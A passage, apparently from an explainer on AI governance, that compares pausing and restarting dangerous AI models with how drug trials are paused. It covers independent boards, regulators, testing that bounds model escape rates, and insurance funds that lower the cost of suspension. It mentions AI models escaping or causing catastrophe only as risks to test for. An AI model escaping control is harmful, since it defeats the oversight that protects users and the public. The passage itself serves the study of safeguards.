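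Drug trials show how an outside body could help decide whether to pause an AI model and when to restart it. O'Brien and colleagues describe how a company reports a serious illness among participants to the regulator and to an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. This process can be slow. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its Covid vaccine trials. Amodei has proposed a regulator that could ban the release of an AI model it finds too dangerous. Such a regulator would need access to closely guarded systems, and it might be too cautious, because people would blame it more readily for a disaster than for keeping a useful model from them.

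OpenAI promised in September to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but OpenAI itself was to judge whether it was confident enough. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and they recommend involving outside testers. Proving that a model is safe takes time, however. To be reasonably sure that a model escapes in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions, testers would need about 30,000 sessions without an escape. If each session lasts a day and they run 1,000 at once, that takes a month. Users go without the model during that time, even if it was safe all along.

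All four remedies would be easier to accept if stopping cost less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a mutual fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. Members would pay into it, and it would need rules to stop careless companies from relying on careful ones. They also advise developers not to sign guarantees of constant service that would pressure them to restore a dangerous model. Backup systems help too, though customers have to pay to maintain them. If backups halved the cost of suspension in the first example to $2 million a day, the developer could justify replacing the filter with a suspension at 38 per cent confidence instead of 78.
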